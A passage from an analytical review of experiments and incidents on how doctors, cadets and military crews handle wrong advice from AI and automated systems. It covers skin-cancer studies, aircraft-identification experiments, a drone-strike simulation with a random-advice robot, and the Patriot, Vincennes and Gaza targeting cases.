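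All of these figures come from simulations in which Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had already given. Nobody worked under the rule. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and an AI system had disagreed, and might examine the lesion more carefully. The rule also needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases (35% in the Vodrahalli data). It only settles yes-or-no questions, because with seven possible diagnoses the tiebreaker could name a third diagnosis.

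The rule also removes the chance to catch an error by reasoning about it. A dermatologist who sees the AI's output might realise that a ruler or a surgical mark in the photograph caused the AI's error, or that the patient's history rules out the suggested diagnosis. If the first doctor and the AI make the same mistake, the case closes without further review.

### Letting confident experts ignore the AI

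Tschandl and colleagues propose that confident experts should ignore the AI. This would keep those experts from following wrong advice, but the AI could no longer correct them when they are wrong.

A hypothetical expert feels confident about 1,000 lesions and is right on 950 of them. The software is right 80% of the time, its mistakes are independent of the expert's, and the expert switches in 30% of disagreements, about the rate among confident experts in the 2020 experiment. Switching would correct 12 of the expert's 50 mistakes but make 57 right answers wrong, so the expert would get 45 more diagnoses right by ignoring the advice. If the expert's confident answers were right only 80% of the time, switching would correct 48 mistakes and introduce 48. The proposal therefore makes sense only for experts whose confident answers are more accurate than the software.

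Even then, the errors may not be equally serious. If the 12 corrections were melanomas that the expert had called moles, and the 57 new errors were mostly moles sent for biopsy, many doctors would still want the advice. A more cautious version would let experts skip the AI only when they are confident that a lesion is malignant. A confident mistake would then usually lead, at worst, to an unnecessary removal.

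The experiment didn't test either version, because every reader saw the advice. The researchers also judged confidence by speed, while a doctor applying the rule would have to judge it by how sure they feel before seeing any output.

### Teaching what the network uses

A network that diagnoses a condition better than doctors may be using a clue they overlook, which people can learn to use. Tschandl and colleagues noticed that their network relied more on the skin around the lesion when predicting actinic keratosis than when predicting anything else. Sun damage causes these lesions, so the surrounding skin is damaged too. The researchers think people miss this because they concentrate on the lesion.

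They tested the idea on 189 fourth-year medical students with no previous knowledge of skin cancer detection. After a 30-minute introduction to dermoscopy, the students diagnosed 25 images. The lecturer then told them to look for sun damage around the lesion, and they took the same test again. Correct diagnoses of actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and overall accuracy from 55.2% to 59.1%.

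The experiment had no control group that retook the test without the extra tip, but the other diagnoses serve as a rough control. Six of the 25 images showed actinic keratoses, and a gain of 14.8 points on those six would raise the overall score by about 3.6 points. That is nearly the whole improvement, so retaking the test did little for scores on the other 19 images. The students may still have chosen actinic keratosis more often just because the lecturer had mentioned it, which would have produced new errors on the other images and could have hidden a benefit from practice. The second test also came straight after the tip, so it doesn't show how long the students remembered it.

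Doctors can still use knowledge gained this way when the software is faulty or unavailable. It might also help them recognise wrong advice, as wound-care training seemed to do in the experiment by Kücking and colleagues. The students saw no AI advice, so their results don't show whether it would.

Someone also has to check that the clue is medically sound. Chanda and colleagues trained their 2024 network, which had to tell melanomas from moles, to concentrate on the lesion. They treated attention to the surrounding skin as a fault, because rulers and surgical marks usually appear there.

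### Results at different levels of experience

The teaching experiment included only students, and the confident-expert rule applies only to experts. Researchers have tested explanations and the confirmation tree on people with a wider range of skill.

In the 2024 experiment by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians with more dermoscopy experience tended to benefit more from explanations, though the correlation was only 0.2. Those who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate group with the plain AI, but lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. A technical explanation may be hard to check for someone who doesn't know the features it names. Their 2025 follow-up found no such correlation, but it measured experience in years as a dermatologist, while the 2024 study asked clinicians how regularly they used dermoscopy.

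Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by unaided accuracy and compared the confirmation tree with ordinary advice. They used only studies in which the same people had answered with and without AI. The table shows the tree's advantage in percentage points.

| Unaided accuracy | Five studies pooled | Vodrahalli data | Chanda data (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 8.0 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
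| Middle third | 3.2 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Highest third | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.4 |

The weakest performers benefited most overall, but neither skin cancer dataset shows this pattern. Luck may explain part of the 8.4 points in the last column. Each clinician in that experiment diagnosed about 15 lesions, so some probably reached the top third through lucky guesses. The tree uses those same first-round answers, while the advice figures come from a separate round in which the luck would not have lasted.

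The tiebreaker's skill made a larger difference. In the pooled studies, when a top performer broke the ties, people in the lowest third did 17 points better under the rule than with advice. They did about a point worse if the tiebreaker also came from the lowest third. Berger and colleagues suggest having less experienced staff judge first and calling on senior doctors only to settle disagreements.

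## Experiments on wrong target identification

A soldier checking a machine's target identification can give up a right answer, just as a dermatologist can change a correct "melanoma" to "mole" on an AI's advice. Several teams have studied how people use AI advice in military tasks, but not all of them included wrong advice. Experiments without it can measure how willing people are to accept a machine's recommendation, but not how often they let an error through.

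### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who become Army officers when they graduate. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university, drawn from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

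After five practice rounds with feedback, both groups classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy using three features of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds per aircraft, and part of every picture was hidden. In the five easier rounds, participants could still see enough to work out the answer, but in the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

After the first answer, participants usually saw a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". They read that this adviser was either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. Half of the recommendations were wrong. In about one in nine rounds, no recommendation appeared and the first answer stood.

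On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Kahn and colleagues also give rates of 8.3% and 18.2%, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI, and attitudes to AI.

### Two denominators

The adjusted rates are about twice as high mainly because they are shares of a smaller set of trials.

The 3.9% is 20 switches in 516 trials. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets who each saw five easier aircraft should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice. The 516 trials therefore seem to include nearly all trials with AI advice, even the half in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The 8.3% comes from a regression that covers only trials with wrong advice. Twenty switches in about 258 such trials would be 7.8%, and the public's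 143 switches in about 796 would be 18%, so the regression's adjustment changed little.

Even the higher rates understate how often people gave way to advice that contradicted them. When there are only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts only the people who were initially right, but the rates are calculated over everyone who saw it, including those who were already wrong.

During practice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and members of the public 52%. If their first answers on the easier aircraft were about as accurate as in practice, the cadets changed roughly 10% of the correct answers that the AI contradicted, and the public changed roughly 35%.

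| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to a wrong AI answer | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of those with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| As a share of right first answers that the AI contradicted (estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The last row is a rough estimate because the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft. If the cadets were right only 60% of the time under pressure, they gave way in about 13% of cases, still far below the public's rate.

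The denominator also undermines the figures for algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to accept good advice. But 44.4% of the 516 cadet trials is 229, and the AI was right in only about 258. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, correct advice contradicted them in only about 60 of those 258 trials. In most of the 229 "rejections", then, the cadet probably already agreed with the AI and kept the same answer.

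The supplement has no breakdown that would confirm this. Without one, the experiment can't be used to estimate algorithm aversion in either group. It also doesn't support the team's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

### Why the cadets were harder to mislead

Many of the civilians were probably guessing. Their average practice score was 52%, and guessing would average 50%. Their scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, close to the 22 expected from pure guessing on five two-choice questions.

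This matters because a person who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by following advice that is right half the time. In the simple model from the planted-error experiments, *t* × (*s* − *a*), a civilian with 52% accuracy who followed the AI in every disagreement would lose 2 percentage points, while a cadet with 77% accuracy would lose 27, so the cadets had much more reason to trust their own judgment.

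Guessing can also look like deference, because someone who picks at random both times will switch from a right answer to a wrong one in a quarter of trials, whatever the AI recommends. Some of the public's 18.2% may therefore come from people who paid attention to neither the advice nor the aircraft.

In the regression, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, but this doesn't show that skill gives no protection. The regression predicts how often a person ends up following the AI across all trials with wrong advice, which is *a* × *g* in the earlier notation, where *g* is the rate of giving way. The result is 9% both for a participant who is right 90% of the time and gives way in 10% of conflicts and for one who is right 50% of the time and gives way in 18%. Skill could therefore make people much harder to mislead without affecting this measure. Five practice rounds are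 also too few to measure anyone's skill well.

The two groups differed in other ways too. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were 72% male and the public sample 43%. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three years between the surveys (2022 to 2025) do not matter, because recognising an aeroplane requires no knowledge of technology. That is a fair defence of the aircraft scores, but attitudes to AI may well have changed in that time. The team accepts that the cadets' greater experience with AI partly reflects the spread of AI tools over the same period.

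The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The simple comparison of 3.9% with 9.0% is significant at the 0.1% level, but it treats each person's five answers as independent. When the team allowed for this in the main regression, the difference was significant only at the 5% level. The 95% confidence intervals for the adjusted rates do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public), so there is probably a real difference between these two groups.

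It is much less clear that training caused the cadets' resistance to wrong advice. West Point teaches all cadets about military technology and the responsible use of AI, and they expect to depend on AI in combat. But West Point also selects its students, and the experiment had no group of new cadets to compare with more advanced ones. If AI education were the main protection, cadets and civilians with more AI background should have resisted wrong advice better, but in the regression they did not. Kahn and colleagues say they can't definitively show that training was responsible.

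### The effect of a "tested" label

Cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine. Across all the recommendations, right and wrong, they switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. It made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%). Young civilians responded to neither distinction. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, without explanation, so the comparisons are more useful than the levels.)

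Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more than an untested one is sensible, since it should be more reliable. But in the experiment, the label was independent of whether the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing from relying on the label. The same habit could make them more vulnerable to the errors of an approved system, the kind soldiers are most likely to use.

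The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to expect benefits from it, but also more likely to consider it dangerous. On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets slightly disagreed. This could help explain why cadets rarely changed their answers, though people's scores on the full set of attitude questions did not predict who followed wrong advice.

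Real advice would also be right more than half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for cadets, they might defer to a good targeting system more often than they deferred to the advice in this experiment.

### Knowledge of AI and the bent curve

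Horowitz and Kahn used the full survey of 9,000 adults to test whether people who know more about AI use it better. They expected something like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they understand. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, those who know a little would rely on it too much, and those who know a lot would do neither.

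They scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, much as in the West Point study. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% at the lowest score, 25% at middle scores and 16% at the highest.

This curve is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula behind it, leaving out the other variables, is:

log odds of switching = constant + 1.289 × *b* − 1.547 × *b*²

where *b* is the AI background score. It yields the reported 16% only when *b* is 1, but nobody in the survey scored above about 0.9. At 0.9, it gives about 19%, hardly different from where the curve began. Few people were anywhere near the top of the scale, since three quarters scored below about 0.31 and only 25 people answered both quiz questions on AI fully correctly. The unadjusted averages also rise and then fall, so the bend may be real, but the survey provides little evidence about people who know a great deal.

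The larger problem is that the curve includes every switch, even those that corrected a mistake. A group that switches 25% of the time may be relying too much on AI or using it well. To find out whether knowledge protects people from wrong advice, researchers would have to plot switches to a wrong answer separately from switches to a right one.

A graph in the appendix comes closer. For people who did badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn compared switches from a wrong answer to a right one with switches from a right answer to a wrong one. At the lowest levels of AI background, about half of these switches were corrections, which is no better than chance. At the highest levels, nearly 70% were. This suggests that knowing about AI may help people judge its advice, though again very few people were at the top of the scale.

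It is also unclear where the cadets fall on the curve. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets' greater background in AI places them further along it, towards appropriate reliance. The cadets' average score was 0.41. In the unadjusted averages, switching peaks at a score of about 0.2, which would put most cadets past the peak. But the fitted curve peaks at 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average. The two papers also calculate the score slightly differently, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

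Skill at the task had a clearer effect. After AI advice, people who got every practice aircraft wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time, while those who got every one right switched 18% of the time. The less skilled people seem to have been more willing to defer, since the advice was right half the time at random and so contradicted experts and novices equally often. In the skin studies, by contrast, novices changed more answers partly because they made more mistakes for a good system to correct.

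The one exception was when a well-tested human analyst gave the advice. People then switched about 24% of the time, no matter how well they had done during practice.

### A robot with random opinions

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people deferred to the AI much more often. In the first of two experiments, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission with a talking humanoid robot as a partner. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference to how often they followed it.

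In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale images for about two thirds of a second each. A symbol on each image marked the place as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had shown. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Before starting, participants saw a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

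When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In 61.9% of cases, their decision about whether to fire contradicted their first identification.

These figures are enough to separate the harm from the benefit. If first answers were as accurate in these trials as they were overall, then:

0.721 × *g* + 0.279 × *u* = 0.583

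0.721 × (1 − *g*) + 0.279 × *u* = 0.538

where *g* and *u* are again the rates of giving up right answers and correcting wrong ones. The upper equation gives the share of answers that people reversed, and the lower one their final accuracy. Solving them gives a *g* of about 53% and a *u* of about 72%.

People were therefore better than chance at telling when the robot was wrong. They scored about 0.5 on Berger and colleagues' discrimination measure, close to the 0.4 in the ten datasets on other tasks. Their own confidence was a useful clue. Those who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66% on average, compared with 49% for those who switched to the robot's. But the robot was wrong in nearly three quarters of the disagreements, so people still lost far more right answers than they gained by switching.

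Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and in hindsight it was, because the robot was guessing. But the participants didn't know that and couldn't easily find out. The symbol had disappeared before they answered, so they couldn't check the robot's claim against the picture, and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. Someone who believed the robot was 80% accurate would have been reasonable to follow it. The robot said it could make mistakes, but participants still rated it as highly intelligent, and those who rated it most intelligent gave way most often.

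The 53% can't be compared directly with the cadets' 10%. The cadets could work out the answer from the shape of the aircraft, and they read their advice on a screen. The drone participants had only a fading memory to rely on, and a lifelike partner told them that they were wrong. A soldier looking at clear video of a vehicle is in a situation closer to the cadets', while one who receives a machine's conclusion from data that nobody has time to read is closer to the drone participants'. How much soldiers can check may therefore matter as much as differences between the soldiers themselves.

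In this experiment, people who first thought the target was civilian were also less likely to change their minds when the robot disagreed than people who first thought it was an enemy. It is reassuring that the robot's advice was less likely to persuade people to strike than to persuade them not to, but reluctance to fire may be weaker in soldiers who believe their own unit is under threat.

In their second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues varied how human the robot seemed. People trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one, and still reversed most of their identifications when the robot disagreed. The researchers note that they designed the task to make the stakes feel high and the answer uncertain, not to copy how armed forces identify targets.

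### Israeli personnel and the decision to strike

The largest experimental study with military participants seems to show the opposite. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets and found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

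Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. He reports no evidence of automation bias, and criticizes legal scholars for often assuming, without evidence, that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests without scrutiny.

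The experiment challenges that assumption, but it doesn't show that the participants would catch a wrong target. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions any recommendation known to be false. Neither does the project description by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which gives the aim as finding out whether people defer more to AI or to human analysts. The result is therefore best treated as a measure of willingness to strike.

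Suppose officers approve 80% of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 65% of those that an AI recommends. (These numbers are invented.) The officers are warier of the AI, but if they approve right and wrong recommendations equally often, they will still approve 65% of its false targets. In Berger and colleagues' terms, the officers have a stronger bias against the AI's advice, but their discrimination is zero.

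It is also hard to call the difference algorithm aversion without knowing how accurate each source was. If the officers had good reason to think human intelligence was more reliable, their caution was appropriate. The human analyst is not a neutral standard, because people can also defer too much to colleagues.

The abstract says that explaining the basis for a recommendation made participants less reluctant to rely on the AI. Shereshevsky goes further and says that more detail eliminated the gap between AI and human sources, but he does not say whether it led people to better decisions. Explanations that make officers approve more strikes are an improvement only if the additional strikes are on the right targets. When Chanda and colleagues added explanations to AI diagnoses of skin lesions, clinicians agreed somewhat more often with incorrect diagnoses, though that increase could have been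 due to chance.

The results may differ from those at West Point because the participants faced different decisions. The cadets, who treated AI and human advice almost alike, only had to identify aircraft, not order an attack, while the Israeli personnel decided whether people should die. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, which fits the stronger effect when collateral damage was high. A soldier might accept a machine's label for a vehicle without much thought and still hesitate to destroy the vehicle based on that label. A wrong label could then enter a report unnoticed, and another officer might later treat it as established.

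The participants also knew that no real strike would follow. Shereshevsky himself cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

### What officers say they trust

Surveys can reach more senior people than most experiments, but they measure attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and many had decades of service. Each read nine descriptions of an AI system in a fictional war and rated how much they would trust it. The descriptions varied at random in features such as the system's precision and purpose and the number of civilians killed.

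Precision had one of the clearest effects on trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for systems with maximum precision, 0.62 for substantial and 0.59 for moderate. The officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence or protecting troops than for strikes, and more when humans kept some control over it or when it was regulated internationally.

Lushenko found only limited differences between ranks. He suggests this reflects a strong shared professional culture. But all of the officers were senior enough to attend a war college, so the survey can't show whether a private and a colonel would agree.

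These are reasonable preferences, but none of the officers had a target to identify or a recommendation to reject. In the experiment by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists' stated trust in the AI was only weakly related to whether they followed its wrong advice. The same may be true of officers. If officers do act on their stated trust, their preference for precision would make them least guarded with the most precise systems. That makes sense as long as the systems remain precise in the field, where the enemy tries to deceive sensors and the terrain may differ from what the software was trained on.

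People's accounts of AI advice can be misleading in other ways. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often objected that a computer has no moral understanding. Nobody who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. When they agreed with the robot, they gave reasons of their own, such as that fewer people would die. We can't tell from their accounts whether those reasons were decisive or whether the robot's advice brought them to mind.

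### Soldiers with different amounts of training

None of these experiments shows how soldiers with different amounts of training respond to the same wrong identifications. In the West Point study, people in military training received wrong advice, but they were all taking the same course. Lushenko compared ranks but did not give participants any identifications to check. The published accounts of the Israeli experiments do not describe any deliberate errors or a comparison of people with different amounts of training.

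Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Horowitz and Kahn were more cautious in their earlier paper, where they wrote that experiments on automation bias rarely deal with military uses. Even if the newer claim is right, cadets are unusual soldiers. They are young, academically selected and at the start of their careers, and they have not yet used a targeting system daily.

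Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military, and mid-career and late-career officers. They leave open whether these groups would be easier or harder to mislead. Older officers may know less about AI but more about aircraft. The experiments so far suggest that skill at the task is more likely to protect them than years of service.

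## Incidents and reports from military systems in use

Accident investigators can establish that a failure happened under real pressure, and often how. They can't tell how often such failures occur, because a crew that spots a wrong identification and holds its fire rarely prompts an inquiry. They also can't tell what a better-trained crew would have done, since each incident involves only one crew.

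### A Tornado that matched a missile's profile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. A later US Army statement identifies the aircraft as a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown.

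At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply and, with about a minute to decide, fired.

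The Patriot software classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. Its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a descending Tornado jet that sent no IFF reply also met those criteria. The jet's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that its crew didn't know about.

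The Patriot crew had little information to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and they couldn't see the wider air picture. The battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. FlightGlobal reports that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. That success would have given them more reason to trust the system.

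### Crew error and instructions to trust the system

The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, none of which was a mistake by an individual operator. They included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's isolation and the fault in the Tornado's IFF. The crew followed the rules of engagement, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

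The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. The operators relied on the Patriot about as much as the Army had taught them to, which was too much for the conditions, so automation bias is a poor description of what they did as individuals.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, came to a similar view. It described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and said operators had learned to trust the software, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

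Two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, the rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the same two aircraft are about one in 20,000. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, even rare misclassifications can account for a large share of the targets a crew fires at. If these counts are complete, the only target that any Patriot crew engaged as an anti-radiation missile in the war was a friendly aircraft, the Tornado. A crew that knew only that the software seldom made mistakes would not have guessed this.

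The 18% isn't the rate at which crews accepted wrong identifications. Calculating that rate would also require the number they rejected, which the Defense Science Board's public summary doesn't give.

Less is public about the F/A-18. The Board says that one of the two aircraft was classified as a ballistic missile, and that must have been the F/A-18. The Board's full report is secret, and according to the summary, there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

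### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. The crew acted against accurate information on their own screens.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the shootdown from the ship's data recordings and the crew's testimony. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that military aircraft also used. The crew decided to fire about seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner. The captain had known of the possible threat for about four of those minutes, and General Crist, the head of US Central Command, judged that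 he really had less than a minute to decide.

The wrong identification probably began with a stray signal. An operator checking the aircraft's IFF received one reply with a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The equipment did not follow a moving aircraft automatically, so the operator may still have been querying the area around the airfield and picked up a military plane on the ground. The operator reported the aircraft as an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the room disputed the identification.

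In the last minute or so, another operator reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although that operator's own screen would have shown it climbing. The recordings show that the airliner climbed continuously until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person convinced that an attack is under way misperceives whatever doesn't fit. The senior air-defence officer passed the operator's report to the captain without checking the console in front of him.

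The reviewing commanders disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that, because an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked. Both men defended the captain's decision and belonged to the organisation under investigation, so their opinions deserve more caution than the recordings.

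### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, states that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. The later West Point paper by Kahn and colleagues repeats the claim and uses the case as an example of algorithm aversion.

The official investigation contradicts this. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" and that this decision was still a matter for human judgment. The 2024 report bases its claim on a 2018 article in the magazine *Proceedings*, although it cites the investigation for other facts.

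Aegis held accurate data, including the aircraft's steady climb, its position inside a civilian air corridor and an IFF code of a type that airliners use. But Crowe noted that an attacker could have used the same type of code or flown in the same corridor. The crew had designated the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone mentioned an F-14. An officer with more time might have worked out from the data that it was an airliner, but Aegis had not produced an identification that the crew could reject.

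The shootdown is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion. The first mistake came from giving too much weight to one machine reading, and the later one from trusting colleagues. The senior air-defence officer testified that he had worked with the people reporting the descent and had no reason to doubt them.

### How the Army and Navy use similar machines

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two systems because they work in much the same way. Both can leave identification to the operator, identify aircraft automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire without human input unless someone intervenes. The two services use them differently.

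Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and critics described the training as rote drills that left little room for judgment. In some of the 2003 incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic mode, which requires human approval, and a person approved the engagement of a misidentified aircraft.

On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and advises getting other aircraft to investigate. It also says that if time is short and the correct reply doesn't come, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy. A crew that doubts its equipment can therefore still fire on a friendly or civilian aircraft.

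The comparison helps show that an organisation can choose how much its operators defer to a machine, but it explains the accidents less well. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it isn't evidence of how the Navy had trained that crew. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was also cut off from most outside information, while the Vincennes crew had a full operations room and a gun battle to manage. These differences could have mattered as much as either service's attitude to automation.

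The report also says that the Patriot's "consistent success" in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged operators to trust it. They may well have believed in that success, but the Patriot also failed during the war. The Register (2004) quotes a US government audit which found that a software problem stopped a Patriot battery at Dhahran from tracking an incoming Scud missile. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. Because the system did not alert the crew to the missile, more scepticism about the targets on the screen would not have helped them.

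*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that software choices made by senior procurement officials and contractors, long before crews used the systems, were central to how software contributed to accident risks in both the Vincennes and Patriot cases. It accepts that human error also played a part. On this view, better operator training would leave an important cause unaddressed.

### Human review of targets in Gaza and Iran

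No comparable public inquiry has examined the targeting software that Israel has used in Gaza. Shereshevsky relies on media reports to describe the two best-known systems, Lavender and the Gospel, which analyse large intelligence datasets and help generate targets.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine cited unnamed intelligence officers as saying that officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person Lavender had marked before approving a strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by Dwoskin, think the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, but they do not give another review time. They say the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

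The two explanations are compatible. If commanders accept lower confidence, more wrong names reach the reviewers, and hurried reviewers catch fewer of them. Even a careful officer might approve a wrong name if the rules allowed a strike at that level of confidence. As with the Patriot, some errors that look like an operator's misplaced trust may come from a threshold someone else set.

Review time is also a poor measure of scrutiny, because twenty seconds may be enough to check one clear fact and an hour may achieve little if the officer sees only the evidence the software selected. Judging the reviews would require knowing what the officers could see and how many wrong recommendations they rejected.

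The number of targets could still put pressure on reviewers. Shereshevsky illustrates the difference with a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. That is about 180 times as many, so the same staff would have less than a hundredth of the time for each. (He uses the example to warn about the scale of lawful destruction.)

Public information about Maven, the American system, mostly concerns speed. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 an Army corps using it needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the war against Iran, it reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes, instead of the hours or days it once took, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets. These figures don't show how closely anyone checked the identifications. The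 software may have replaced clerical work and left more time for checking, or it may have removed people who would have noticed mistakes.

Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, says commanders have a reason to defer to such systems. A commander who wrongly overrules the software may look reckless, while one who follows it can say he used the best tool available. Hay acknowledges that the full extent of automation bias in Army units under combat stress is still unknown.

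### What the records say about training

Both crews were trained by official standards. The British board called the Patriot crew "fully trained", and the Vincennes investigation found the ship's training satisfactory. FlightGlobal describes the Patriot operators as "newly trained", which may also be true, since they could have completed their training and still had little experience.

Before that war, Patriot crews had trained mostly to recognise generic threats, and too little to recognise the weapons Iraq actually had or to spot false alarms. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers controlling Patriot engagements had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, so some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had faded.

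On the Vincennes, experience did not prevent the error either. The captain had moved his best air-defence officer, who had served on the ship for five years, to a seat beside him. The officer's replacement had qualified only through on-the-job training, and Crist thought the change removed a double check on the operators' reports. But the experienced officer himself passed on the false report that the aircraft was descending, without looking at the display, which he knew how to read.

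Crews seem to need practice in checking one another as well as in operating the equipment. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews received automated cues with their electronic checklists. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less before deciding. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe recommended that a senior officer confirm important reports, such as a change in altitude, when the captain is about to fire. He also wanted the main screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, to make checking faster. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans to modify the displays and to give Aegis operators psychological tests.

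The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training. More control would help only if operators could tell a friendly aircraft from a missile when the software had confused the two, and the Army's training had given them little practice at that.

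## How far the clinical findings carry over to soldiers

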